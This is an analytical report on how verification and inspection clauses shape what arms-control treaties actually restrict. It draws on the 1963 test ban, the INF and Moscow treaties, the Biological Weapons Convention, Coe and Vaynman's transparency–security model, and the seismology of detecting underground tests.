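# How Verification and Inspection Clauses Change What International Agreements Restrict

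## What verification clauses contain and how they can change a restriction

Most international agreements that limit weapons contain both restrictions and verification clauses. The restrictions state what the parties may not build, keep, test or do. The verification clauses set out how the parties check compliance, including which objects they count, where inspectors may go, what the inspectors may measure, and who decides what the measurements mean. Negotiators usually settle both together, so a government that dislikes foreign inspections, or doubts that it could detect cheating, can press for a narrower ban as well as for different inspections.

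The United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union spent nearly five years trying to ban every nuclear test, but the treaty they signed in 1963 bans only explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It leaves underground testing lawful as long as the radioactive debris stays inside the testing state's borders. Underground explosions were the hardest to check from a distance because their signals resemble those of earthquakes, and the governments could not agree on inspections to settle the doubtful cases. According to Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, the treaty ended the superpowers' atmospheric tests and made underground tests routine.

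### The vocabulary

Arms control has no official dictionary, and negotiators tend to use whatever words can attract consensus. Most of the definitions below follow *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). This report adds the terms "restriction," for what a treaty forbids, and "effective restriction," for what a party would hesitate to do.

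| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction | What an agreement forbids or limits, as its text states it | The 1963 treaty bans nuclear explosions under water |
| Effective restriction | What a party cannot do without a real risk that others will detect it and respond | A ban on extra missiles restricts little if nobody may look where a party would hide them |
| Monitoring | Collecting information about what a party does | Cameras in a nuclear plant take pictures on a schedule |
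| Verification | Using that information to judge whether a party complies | Officials decide whether a tremor was a forbidden test |
| National technical means | A state's own satellites, seismographs and other sensors, used without entering the other party's territory | A satellite photographs missile silos |
| On-site inspection | A visit by foreign or international inspectors to a place under a party's control | Inspectors compare the missiles at a base with the official list |
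| Declaration | A party's own statement of the items, places or activities an agreement covers | A government reports its troop numbers before reductions begin |
| Challenge inspection | An inspection demanded on suspicion, which may include undeclared places | One state asks for a visit to a chemical factory that another never listed |
| Managed access | Rules that let the inspected party shield secrets while inspectors check compliance | Staff cover equipment with shrouds and switch off certain computers |

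UNIDIR treats the gathering of information as part of verification. It is useful to keep monitoring separate, however, because governments can reach opposite conclusions from the same data. *Verification*, a 1985 book from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), divides the process into stages, from monitoring through data processing, analysis and identification to evaluation and response, and notes that political judgement matters more at each successive stage. The book also objects to calling satellites "non-intrusive". The term means only that no foreigner has crossed the border, and a state that photographs another's territory and listens to its radio traffic still learns a great deal.

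### Seven choices inside a verification clause

A verification clause has to specify what the parties count, the threshold at which coverage begins, which places inspectors can visit, how they get access, what information they take away, who judges that information, and what happens after an adverse finding. Each of these choices can make the restriction in practice differ from the written one.

To count weapons, both sides need a unit they can recognise. Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026) explain in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* that the nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow mainly counted missiles, submarines and bombers, and dealt with warheads only through accounting rules. But even large objects can be hard to tell apart. From orbit, a bomber that carries nuclear cruise missiles may look just like one that does not. The SALT II treaty of 1979 set different limits for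 such bombers, so it required the two countries to build them with visible differences, or with differences tied to their function that the other side's sensors could detect.

The threshold is the size above which an activity must be declared, inspected or stopped. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 requires advance notice of military manoeuvres in Europe that involve more than 25,000 troops, so an army could exercise with 24,000 without giving notice. Setting every threshold close to zero would not solve the problem because, as SIPRI explains, sensitive monitoring produces false alarms, innocent events that resemble violations. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more real violations go undetected. Measurement error also makes it harder to tell whether a limit has been exceeded. SALT II forbade any change of more than 5 per cent in the throw-weight of an existing missile type,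 roughly the payload the missile can deliver. SIPRI considers the possibility that the available techniques could establish such a change with only about 50 per cent confidence.

Inspectors' access depends heavily on lists of sites. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, under which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of ground-launched missiles, opened the operating bases and support facilities named in an attached memorandum. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed in 1991, also included "suspect sites" where activity limited by the treaty might be taking place. The weakness of a list is that a government that cheats will do so at an unlisted site. The Antarctic Treaty, by contrast, lets any party inspect anything, and SIPRI rates those inspections as having very little military or political significance. The treaty permits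 only peaceful installations, so a government reveals few secrets by agreeing to inspections.

Access rules determine whether an inspector with a right to visit can actually enter a site. UNIDIR describes two voting systems for challenge inspections. Under a "red light" rule, the inspection goes ahead unless a treaty body votes to stop it. Under a "green light" rule, it goes ahead only if the body votes in favour. If the members are deadlocked, the inspection therefore proceeds under red light but not under green light. Many treaties also fix the notice period, let the host object to individual inspectors, and cap the number of visits with quotas. Mayhew and colleagues cite cost and disruption as the reason regular inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention generally take place no more than three times in ten years.

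Once inside, inspectors usually work under protocols that ban anything not explicitly allowed. The INF Treaty let them X-ray missile canisters to identify the type of missile, but at a resolution too coarse to reveal design secrets. Such limits need not weaken a check if inspectors can still get the data they need. Vague rules are more dangerous. *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a 2011 Congressional Research Service report, gives the example of telemetry, the data that a missile transmits during a test flight. SALT II banned encrypting telemetry where that would impede verification, but it did not specify which data verification required, so the country testing the missile decided for itself. START removed this discretion by banning encryption and requiring the two sides to exchange telemetry tapes.

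An international body may judge compliance, or each government may judge for itself, as in the treaties between Washington and Moscow. The Congressional Research Service regards this judgment as more political than technical, since the treaty language may be unclear and some of the evidence will stay ambiguous. The standard of proof can also change with the politics. During the 1970s, US officials called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if they could detect a militarily significant violation in time to offset it. The Reagan administration replaced this with "effective verification", which also covered violations that did political but not military harm. When officials later defended treaties before the Senate, the two standards looked much alike.

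A party that finds a violation can stay silent, perhaps to protect an intelligence source, or it can raise the matter quietly through diplomacy, make a public accusation, or withdraw from the treaty. Many treaties set up a commission where the parties can discuss suspicions in private. The INF Treaty had one, and Mayhew and colleagues attribute the treaty's collapse in 2019 partly to the failure to make full use of it. Detecting violations restricts very little if no response is likely. Many American analysts opposed the treaties of the 1970s and 1980s because they expected the US government to catch Soviet violations and then do nothing.

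Small weaknesses in verification compound. A hidden violation might meet a response only if five things go right: the place is open to inspection, the inspectors get in, they leave with usable data, the judges call it a violation, and some party acts. If each has an independent 80% chance of going right, the whole sequence succeeds about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). This estimate is too low where satellites, declarations and inspectors all cover the same activity, because one source may catch what another misses. UNIDIR points out that a verification system can deter without being near perfect, since a violator can never be certain of escaping notice. A one-in-three chance of a response might well deter a government that values its reputation, but a government that does not mind exposure would ignore a much higher chance.

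### Narrowing, nullifying and broadening

Verification narrows a restriction when it reduces what is forbidden. This can happen during drafting, when negotiators drop an activity because they cannot agree how to check it, as they did with underground nuclear tests in 1963. It can also happen in practice, when a ban is worded broadly but a threshold, a closed site or a right of refusal keeps part of what it covers from being checked. UNIDIR's handbook says that verification logically follows the scope of a treaty, but that the cost and intrusiveness of inspections sometimes make negotiators reconsider the scope.

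The most extreme change is nullification, where the ban remains in the text but binds nobody. The Moscow Treaty of 2002 came close to this. It committed the United States and Russia to hold no more than 2,200 deployed strategic warheads on 31 December 2012. It had no verification provisions and no agreed definition of the warheads it limited, so each side declared whatever number it chose to count and the other could not confirm the figure. The Congressional Research Service notes that neither country could violate the limit before that final date. New START entered into force in February 2011 and replaced the treaty, so the date never mattered. The Bush administration had defended the Moscow Treaty's missing clauses on the ground that both governments intended to make the cuts anyway. If so, the treaty added little to what they already planned to do.

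Parties can also broaden a restriction, forbidding more than they otherwise would so that compliance can be checked. A small permitted stock of missiles makes a larger illegal one easier to hide, whereas under a total ban a single missile proves a violation. UNIDIR reports that this reasoning encouraged the INF negotiators to agree to a total ban. What the Congressional Research Service calls collateral constraints broaden a restriction less drastically, for example by requiring parties to keep all limited weapons at specified facilities. A missile found anywhere else then violates the treaty even if the total number is within the limit.

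All three effects are comparisons, so they depend on the choice of baseline. For 1963 the natural baseline is the total test ban that the three governments had negotiated over for years. Compared with no treaty at all, the 1963 treaty is a gain, and UNIDIR notes that the promise of credible verification can itself persuade a state to sign. A proposed ban can also be a misleading baseline, because a government can propose a sweeping ban when it expects a refusal. If a treaty falls short of such a proposal, that does not mean an achievable restriction was lost.

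### Cause or pretext

When negotiators blame verification for leaving an activity out of a treaty, there are two possible explanations. The governments may have wanted the wider ban but failed to find a way of checking it that they could all accept. Or one of them may have wanted to continue the activity and used verification as a respectable reason to do so. To distinguish these cases, a reader can ask whether that government would have accepted the wider ban if the verification problem had been solved. The question applies both to governments that demand inspections and to those that refuse them, since a government may also complain about spying to hide its wish to continue the activity.

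The Congressional Research Service attributes the test ban's omission of underground tests only "in part" to the dispute over inspections. In April 1963 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, argued that American superiority required nuclear tests in all environments. No quota of inspections could have met that objection. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, later wrote that inspectors would have discovered how weak his country was.

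Internal records are the best evidence, because they can show what officials argued for when no foreign government was listening. Verification probably influenced a government's position if that position changed as its scientists revised their estimates of what they could detect, and probably didn't if senior officials opposed the ban whatever the estimates were. Archives have their own bias, though. Burr and Montford's collection consists of US government documents, and for Khrushchev's motives they use a memoir, which a retired politician writes with his reputation in mind.

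When government archives are closed, rejected offers can help show whether a government's verification demands are sincere. A government that turns down an arrangement meeting its stated demand, or answers each concession with a new demand, shows that it was insincere. A government that keeps lowering its demand looks more sincere, as the United States did over the number of inspections in the test-ban talks. But lowering a demand is weaker evidence than it seems, because a government risks nothing by offering a concession that the other side is certain to refuse.

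When a government keeps objecting that a treaty can't be verified after the technical problem has been solved, this suggests that its objection is political. SIPRI's *The politics of verification*, a chapter of the 1985 book, remarks that a technical problem once solved stays solved, while political progress can reverse almost overnight. SIPRI saw something like this in the treaties then under discussion, on nuclear tests, chemical weapons and forces in Europe. They contained more thorough verification than earlier agreements, yet Western states still usually gave inadequate verifiability as their reason for not signing. That looks like a pretext, because Washington had left two earlier test-limitation treaties unratified, and with them new exchanges of seismic data that might have shown how to verify a total ban. The unratified treaties count against the more charitable reading, that the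 treaties under discussion covered more important weapons and missing a violation would have been more serious.

Another check is to compare a government's conduct across treaties. If it insists on strict inspection for a limit it dislikes but waives inspection for one it likes, it is basing its standard on its preferences. The comparison works only when relations between the parties are similar, since rivals reasonably ask for more proof than partners do. The Moscow Treaty, for example, lacked verification clauses partly because relations were better in 2002.

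None of these tests assumes that everyone in a government has the same motive. SIPRI asks whether the Soviet Union demonstrates its compliance to the US President or to the US Senate, and we can similarly ask whose motives matter. A scientist may sincerely doubt that a seismograph can detect a small explosion, while a general who wants to keep testing repeats that doubt in public. Verification is then the scientist's real reason for objecting but only a pretext for the general. Which of them decided the matter depends on whose consent the leader needed.

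## Why states agree to weak or narrow inspection

A government that wants to inspect its rival usually has to let the rival inspect it in return. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that the danger of being inspected is the main obstacle to limiting arms. The paper begins with the question of why two states don't agree beforehand to the settlement they would reach after an arms race, which could in principle save them the cost of the weapons. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. But a state can remove that fear by giving its rival enough access to its territory, so a full explanation must also cover why states refuse to give it.

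### The transparency–security trade-off

The model has two states in dispute over something they can divide. One of them may try to arm. The other watches it and can respond with war, sanctions or weapons of its own, all of which do damage or use up resources. In each of a series of short periods, the watching state either takes one of these actions or offers a division. The other state decides whether to admit inspectors, whether to accept the offer, and whether to invest in an attempt to arm, which may fail.

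Without a deal, one state tries to arm because a stronger military would force its rival to make better offers. The rival watches and either tolerates the buildup or responds. Under a deal, the first state gives up arming, and its rival gives it a better share of whatever they dispute in return. Both end up better off because they avoid the expense of arming and responding.

The deal holds only if cheating does not pay. For a state that admits no inspectors, Coe and Vaynman's condition is, in slightly simplified notation:

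δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds within one period, τ is the chance that the watching state detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded, and k is the cost of the attempt. G is what a cheat gains by becoming armed, compared with being caught and punished. S is the two states' combined surplus from the deal, which is also the most that the watching state can offer as a reward. The discount factor δ, slightly below 1, gives the next period a little less weight than the present one. The left side is the reward a cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is the expected net gain from cheating.

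Some invented numbers illustrate the condition. Suppose a period is a month, δ is 0.99, and the disputed benefits are worth 1 unit a month, or 100 units in all. A conflict today would destroy 4 units, leaving 30 for the state that might arm and 66 for its rival. Once armed, the first state could get 70. Each month of trying to arm costs it 0.1 units. If an attempt has a 1% chance of success each month, the rival needs only about a 7% monthly chance of detecting it. If the chance of success is 5%, the rival needs about a 45% monthly chance of detecting it.

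Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. It is higher for states that can arm quickly and for weapons that would greatly change the balance of power. They infer that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden bombs matter less when a state is already allowed a hundred. Both this inference and the INF negotiators' case for a total ban can be right, because a total ban makes violations easier to recognise but also makes each undetected violation more valuable.

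Sometimes satellites and spies are enough to meet the requirement. When they are not, the watching state needs inspectors, and inspectors who look for banned weapons also learn about the base's defences and the condition of its other forces. That knowledge improves the inspecting state's prospects in a war. If its prospects improve enough, the inspecting state does better by attacking than by keeping the deal, so the other state refuses to let inspectors in. In the example with a 1% chance of success, the inspecting state's value from conflict can rise from 66 to just under 70. Beyond that point the deal fails, because the other state can get about 30 by expelling the inspectors and arming, and the 100 units available cannot cover both shares. Coe and Vaynman call this limit the security requirement.

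An acceptable inspection clause has to fall between the minimum and the ceiling. Where a little access reveals many secrets, the minimum is above the ceiling and no clause will satisfy both states. When the minimum is below the ceiling, the parties need not go beyond it, so they may reasonably choose inspections that could miss some violations. Coe and Vaynman conclude that perfect monitoring is never necessary.

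Coe and Vaynman also find that if inspections revealed nothing except whether a state was arming, a deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat. With perfect monitoring, the watching state would learn of a violation at once and could respond as it would have done without a deal, so signing would not make it less secure. This result depends on assuming that each government acts as a single person, that the two can compensate each other for restraint, and that monitoring costs little. The basic model also leaves out false alarms. Coe and Vaynman expect a modest rate of them to change little, but a high rate would make deals harder to sustain because honest states would be punished too.

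### Iraq, the interwar navies and the Cold War

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but American intelligence could not supply it alone. Iraq had hidden most of its biological programme for years, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. Iraq admitted UN inspectors but obstructed them, mostly at Saddam's palaces and at sites of the Special Security Office. The palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but Saddam also lived in them, and the Special Security Office both concealed the weapons programmes and guarded him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Captured recordings of Saddam's meetings show that his officials worried that inspections could threaten the regime's security. American officials took the obstruction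 as a sign of guilt, but Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this danger Iraq would have accepted even the most intrusive inspections and the 2003 war would not have happened. The recordings are good evidence for the first claim. The second also depends on Washington accepting proof of disarmament and leaving Saddam in power, even though it was trying to overthrow him. Coe and Vaynman regard the campaign against him as largely a means of ending the weapons programmes. If American officials also wanted him gone for other reasons, even complete transparency would not have led to a settlement.

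Between the world wars, the main naval powers limited their large warships without inspections, in treaties signed at Washington in 1922 and London in 1930. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty expected to hear about one from its ordinary sources. The same governments discussed limits on armies and air forces but agreed on none. Civilian aircraft factories could switch to military production, and conscription gave a country a large trained reserve, so limits on these forces would have needed inspectors. Allied inspectors had already done this work in defeated Germany, and British and French officials thought it had succeeded.

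But Britain did not want such inspections at home. In 1932 the Admiralty warned the Cabinet that inspectors might discover stocks of war material that had "dwindled to a dangerously low level". France relied on a British guarantee against German attack, and inspections of British depots would have given it reason to doubt that guarantee. Officials raised the worry in private discussions, so they probably did not invent it as an excuse for foreign delegations.

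Coe and Vaynman compare two rounds of Cold War negotiation over the same missiles. In the first round of the INF talks (1980 to 1983), the United States proposed inspections at any time and place. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually concluded that they could not accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and radar. In the second round (1985 to 1987), the United States asked for intrusive inspections but access to only one missile factory, with a sensor that would keep missile designs secret. Soviet leaders had meanwhile decided that their military resisted inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence. The two governments signed the treaty in 1987, although the Americans understood that some violations could escape detection.

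The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40% of world military spending over the past two centuries, but the trade-off did not necessarily cause all of that spending.

### Which technologies are hard to inspect

The severity of the trade-off depends partly on what the treaty limits. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) uses two variables to explain how technologies differ. The first is distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell a military use from a civilian one. It depends on an object's physical features, how it is developed, where it is deployed, and how quickly it could be converted from one use to the other. When distinguishability is low, a state needs more information to detect a violation.

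The second variable is integration, or how widely armed forces and civilian industry use the technology. An inspector who examines a factory for armed drones may also learn about many other drones, other products made there, and how many drones the country could build in wartime. An inspector at a uranium enrichment plant learns much less about the rest of a country's forces. When integration is high, each visit is therefore more dangerous to the inspected state and can also expose trade secrets.

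| | Few military and civilian uses | Many military or civilian uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Best prospects for agreement, as with long-range missiles after about 1970 | Agreements that rely on satellites and spies or closely restrict inspectors, as with warships |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Intrusive inspection of a narrow set of activities, as with nuclear fuel production | A "dead zone" where agreements fail, as with cyber weapons and drones |

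Vaynman and Volpe test these predictions on 24 technologies, some of which changed category over time, giving 29 cases. Satellites were one that changed. In the 1960s they were few and specialised, and American intelligence could tell what Soviet ones were for, so the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 could ban nuclear weapons in orbit without verification provisions. By the late 1970s satellites supported ordinary military operations and commercial services, and civilian spacecraft could manoeuvre close to other objects in orbit.

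When the Carter administration tried to negotiate a ban on anti-satellite weapons in 1978, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the US Space Shuttle, because a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also dock with it to sabotage it. The Americans refused to restrict the Shuttle but struggled to show that it was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections might help in principle but could create an unacceptable risk of disclosing information. Agreements on this technology stopped once its military and peaceful uses became hard to tell apart and inspections risked revealing too much. This change within one technology is better evidence that such problems prevent agreement than a comparison between two unrelated weapons. Relations between Washington and Moscow also worsened in these years, although the talks had stalled over verification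 before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979.

The two articles differ on why an attempt to freeze missile numbers failed in 1964 but the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) succeeded in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe give more weight to the fact that military missiles became easier to tell apart from space rockets. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union launched both from similar pads and used the same boosters for both. By the end of the decade it was putting the missiles in underground silos, and in a 1971 estimate American intelligence easily distinguished the two. If Vaynman and Volpe are right, better sensors alone may not be enough to make a treaty work when the civilian and military versions of what it limits look the same.

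The researchers had to code each technology as high or low on both variables while knowing which agreements had succeeded, which weakens the study. They published their coding rules, but the dead zone contains only five cases, so one mistaken classification would matter. One of the five, biotechnology, does have a treaty.

### Shallow promises

Governments can also make an agreement acceptable by promising less. Raustiala (2005), in *Form and Substance in International Agreements*, distinguishes an agreement's legal form, its depth (how much it requires states to change their policies), and its arrangements for monitoring and dealing with violations. He argues that states trade these features against each other. Because a legally binding promise is riskier, a government making one may promise less or keep the monitoring weak. A non-binding pledge is less risky and may leave room for deeper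 commitments or closer review.

Whether an agreement is legally binding is a poor guide to how much it restricts states in practice. The Moscow Treaty of 2002 was legally binding, but the White House described it as codifying cuts that the two presidents had already announced. The Helsinki Final Act was only a political pledge, yet it required advance notice of large military exercises. Raustiala argues that powerful states can usually shape an agreement to suit themselves, so the same text may require large changes from a weak state but almost none from a strong one.

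George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996) that states may comply with many weakly enforced treaties because those treaties require little of them. They were responding to scholars who had concluded from states' usual compliance with such treaties that enforcement matters little. They measure a treaty's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. A treaty that requires states only to carry on as before can have perfect compliance and no effect. As a treaty becomes deeper, parties gain more by cheating, so they need stronger enforcement to keep cooperating.

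High compliance under weak inspection has at least two explanations. The parties may have found the minimum access needed to verify a demanding restriction, as the INF negotiators apparently did, or the treaty may have restricted nothing they wanted to do. Telling these apart requires estimating what each party would have done without the treaty, which can differ between parties.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

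The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, contains one of the broadest bans in arms control. Its parties may never develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, or weapons designed to deliver them. The convention does not list forbidden organisms or set a threshold quantity, because an organism that is legal in vaccine research can be illegal in a weapons program. It also has no inspectorate or routine inspections. A party that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto an investigation.

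The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention required little change from the United States, since President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969. It required much more of the Soviet Union, which signed and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments understood the scale of the programme only after one of its senior scientists defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. Britain, the United States and Russia then arranged to visit each other's sites, but the visits ended in the mid-1990s without any agreement on access to Russia's military laboratories.

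Vaynman and Volpe place biotechnology in the dead zone from 1953 onwards because its agents are microscopic, its equipment has peaceful uses, and its industry reaches into much of the economy. They acknowledge that the Biological Weapons Convention is an exception to their prediction, but count it as support because its verification problems left it flawed. This is generous to the theory, because if a missing treaty and a flawed treaty both confirm it, only a treaty that works could count against it. The theory explains which treaties can be verified better than it explains which treaties states will sign. Raustiala and Downs help explain why states sign, because a state that has already given up a weapon, or that expects never to face an inspector, can agree to a sweeping ban while giving up little.

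From 1995 to 2001, the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection provisions, negotiated a protocol to add them. It would have required declarations of the most relevant laboratories and factories, visits to some of the declared sites, and investigations when a party suspected a violation. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft and said it could not support the text even with changes. Its representatives argued mainly that the protocol would not make the convention verifiable or deter a state determined to cheat, that it would endanger biodefence and pharmaceutical industry secrets, and that it could weaken export controls.

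Supporters of the draft, including many European governments, answered that nobody had expected it to prove compliance. They argued that declarations and visits would make a secret programme harder to run, because a violator would have to keep a false story consistent over many years. Managed access would protect commercial and military secrets, much as it did in chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention. They also replied that the text let governments keep their own export controls. Some critics pointed out that American negotiators had pressed for the weaker visits they were now complaining about.

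The United States called the same inspections both too weak and too intrusive. In Coe and Vaynman's model, these objections are consistent if detecting violations requires more access than a state can safely allow. The United States had reason to believe this was the case. Shortly before the rejection, one of its agencies had secretly assembled a small germ-production plant from commercial equipment to find out whether terrorists could do the same. Inspectors would have difficulty finding a plant like that, and Washington did not want foreigners to see it.

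The convention still has no inspection system. In December 2022 its parties set up a working group to address compliance and verification, among other subjects, and in September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. In *Proving the Negative* (August 2026), Daley attributes the lack of a standing international verification regime partly to the physical nature of biotechnology and partly to ordinary political disputes over commercial confidentiality, biodefence and export controls.

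### "Adequate" verification as a political standard

Allan Krass, the physicist who wrote SIPRI's 1985 book on verification, and Nancy Gallagher, a political scientist who studied the nuclear test-ban negotiations, give domestic politics a larger role. They accept that governments worry about espionage, but they do not think this worry is usually decisive. As Daley summarises Gallagher's history, instruments have real detection limits and false-alarm rates, but politicians decide how much of the remaining risk to accept. Opponents of a treaty can therefore assume the worst about a genuine uncertainty and demand that negotiators remove it. They can raise the standard again after each improvement, because some method of evasion is always conceivable.

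Coe and Vaynman reply that sceptics at home have this power only because the trade-off is severe. If the other side could safely allow more access, it would allow enough to satisfy them. They also argue that even people who want military superiority should prefer to preserve it through a treaty, because that is cheaper. This second argument is less convincing. A treaty that openly preserves one side's superiority has to offer the other side something in return, and a general who wants a new weapon has no reason to care whether giving it up saves his government money. The US Joint Chiefs' objection to a test ban in 1963 was of this kind.

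The two accounts lead to different predictions about what happens when someone invents a less intrusive way to check compliance. Coe and Vaynman expect agreement to become more likely, because the new method provides the same transparency at less risk, while Gallagher and Krass expect opponents to find a new deficiency. The accounts also differ on where objections should come from. If secrecy is the obstacle, the government facing inspection should resist hardest at the sites where it keeps unrelated secrets, as Saddam did. If opponents use adequacy as a political weapon, the loudest complaints should come from people who dislike the restriction itself, and they should complain that the inspections are too weak. Coe and Vaynman expect positions to change when sensors, weapons or the danger of attack change, whereas under the political account they should change after elections and reshuffles,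 even if the technology stays the same.

The INF Treaty supports Coe and Vaynman's first prediction, since new inspection procedures preceded an agreement. But the Soviet change of mind is hard to explain with a model that treats each government as a single actor. Soviet leaders accepted inspections partly because they stopped believing their own military about the danger. How severe a government considers the trade-off can thus depend on which officials its leader trusts. This makes the accounts harder to separate, because a political victory inside a government can look from outside like a new assessment of the risk.

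The evidence from the rejection of the biological weapons protocol is also mixed. The American objections about biodefence and industry fit Coe and Vaynman's argument well. But the rejection came six months after George W. Bush replaced Bill Clinton, whose administration had taken part in the negotiations, and biotechnology had hardly changed in that time. Several European governments with large pharmaceutical industries were also willing to accept the draft, so the technology alone cannot explain the refusal. Those governments had smaller biodefence programmes to protect, however, so Coe and Vaynman's argument could still explain part of the difference. The refusal to consider any amended version fits the political account better, unless American officials had really concluded that no level of access could be both useful and safe.

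## Activities left out because they were hard to check: nuclear test bans

Coe and Vaynman predict that better detection brings wider agreement, while Gallagher and Krass predict that opponents will then find a new deficiency. The history of nuclear test bans lets us compare these predictions because seismologists became far better at recognising underground explosions between 1958 and 1996, and governments negotiated over a total test ban at the start and end of that period.

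### Earthquakes and explosions

In July 1958 scientists from both Cold War blocs met in Geneva, at the Conference of Experts, to work out how to monitor a ban on all nuclear tests. They had little trouble with most environments. An explosion in the air produces sound waves, radio signals and radioactive debris, and the sound of an underwater explosion carries a long way. But a deeply buried explosion can trap its debris, so that only seismic waves escape. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) reports that the experts had data from only one such explosion, an American test in Nevada the year before with the energy of 1,700 tons of TNT (1.7 kilotons). About ten earthquakes a day produce seismic waves of similar size.

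The only method the experts accepted for telling explosions from earthquakes used the direction in which the ground first moved. An explosion pushes rock outward in every direction, so the first wave should lift the ground at every station. In an earthquake, rock slips along a fault, and at least some stations should record a downward movement first. The method was unreliable in practice because a weak wave tends to emerge gradually from the background noise, and nobody can tell whether it began by going up or down.

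More seismic stations would make smaller explosions identifiable. Two American physicists calculated that the world would need about 650 stations to identify 90% of events equivalent to one kiloton or more. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110. William Penney, who led the British delegation, suggested a compromise of 160 to 170, which he expected to identify 90% of events of five kilotons or more. That would leave 20 unexplained events a year by the Soviet estimate, or 100 by the American one. Inspectors would have to visit the sites to look for evidence that a distant seismograph cannot record, such as a drill hole, a collapsed cavity or radioactive gas. The conference recommended Penney's network, but it did not settle whether a suspicious event would automatically lead to an inspection, as the West wanted, or each government could veto one, as the Soviet Union wanted.

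Within months American officials became much more pessimistic. New tests in Nevada suggested that Penney's network could reliably identify only explosions of about 20 kilotons or more. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that each year 100 to 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China would look like five-kiloton explosions. Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated that setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity could weaken its signal by a factor of up to 300. A US government panel thought that a factor of ten was more realistic. Soviet negotiators asked why a country that was serious about a ban would spend money on ways to get round it.

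Romney's estimate was far too high. By the early 1970s seismologists knew that the true number was about zero. He had overestimated the number of earthquakes and underestimated both the network's sensitivity and the strength of the signal from each kiloton. The mistake was probably honest, because only two of the eight new Nevada explosions had produced usable data.

Seismologists eventually learned to tell underground explosions from earthquakes by comparing the seismic waves that travel through the Earth's interior with those that spread along its surface. An earthquake makes much stronger surface waves than an explosion whose interior waves are the same size. James Brune and his colleagues reported in 1963 that the difference was usually five- to tenfold. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as the United States had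 wanted in 1963, when negotiators left those tests out of the ban.

### Three inspections or seven

The Soviet Union wanted the ban first and the controls later. The SIPRI chapter *The politics of verification* quotes the Soviet ambassador Semyon Tsarapkin comparing the talks to an argument about how to preserve a bearskin while the bear was still in the woods. American negotiators thought it foolish to agree to a ban before they knew whether anyone could enforce it.

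President Eisenhower tried to get around the problem in April 1959 by proposing a treaty that covered only tests in the atmosphere and the ocean. Khrushchev refused because the United States could go on testing underground and in space. In 1960 the United States offered to include underground explosions above magnitude 4.75, which American experts equated with about 20 kilotons, and proposed roughly 20 inspections a year in the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union accepted the magnitude limit but not the inspection quota, and it also wanted a moratorium on smaller tests. Both countries resumed testing in 1961. In August 1962 the Western powers offered a choice between a ban on all tests with inspections and a ban without inspections that left out underground tests. The Soviet Union rejected both.

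New research meanwhile reduced the number of events that might need inspection. Seismologists cut their estimate of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 a year to 40, and they expected to identify all but 10 to 15 events of that size. The United States had been asking for 12 to 20 inspections a year. It lowered its demand to eight to ten late in 1962 and to seven early in 1963, but Khrushchev offered two or three.

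Part of this dispute was a misunderstanding. The U.S. Department of State's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, an official digest of the archives, describes two private conversations, held without an interpreter, between the American negotiator Arthur Dean and a Soviet deputy foreign minister. Soviet officials apparently believed afterward that Dean would accept two to four inspections, but Dean maintained that he had said eight to ten. In December 1962 Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy to accept the supposed offer, and Kennedy replied that there was no such offer.

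A calculation shows how much the number of inspections mattered. Suppose that twelve suspicious events occur in a year, that three of them are secret tests, and that inspectors choose events at random and always recognise a test when they visit one. With seven inspections they catch at least one test about 95% of the time, and with three inspections about 62% of the time. If only one of the twelve events is a test, the chances are 58% and 25%. A government deciding whether to cheat would notice the difference, but seismology cannot be used to determine which chance is high enough. Daley therefore describes the choice of either seven or three inspections as a political judgement about how much uncertainty to accept.

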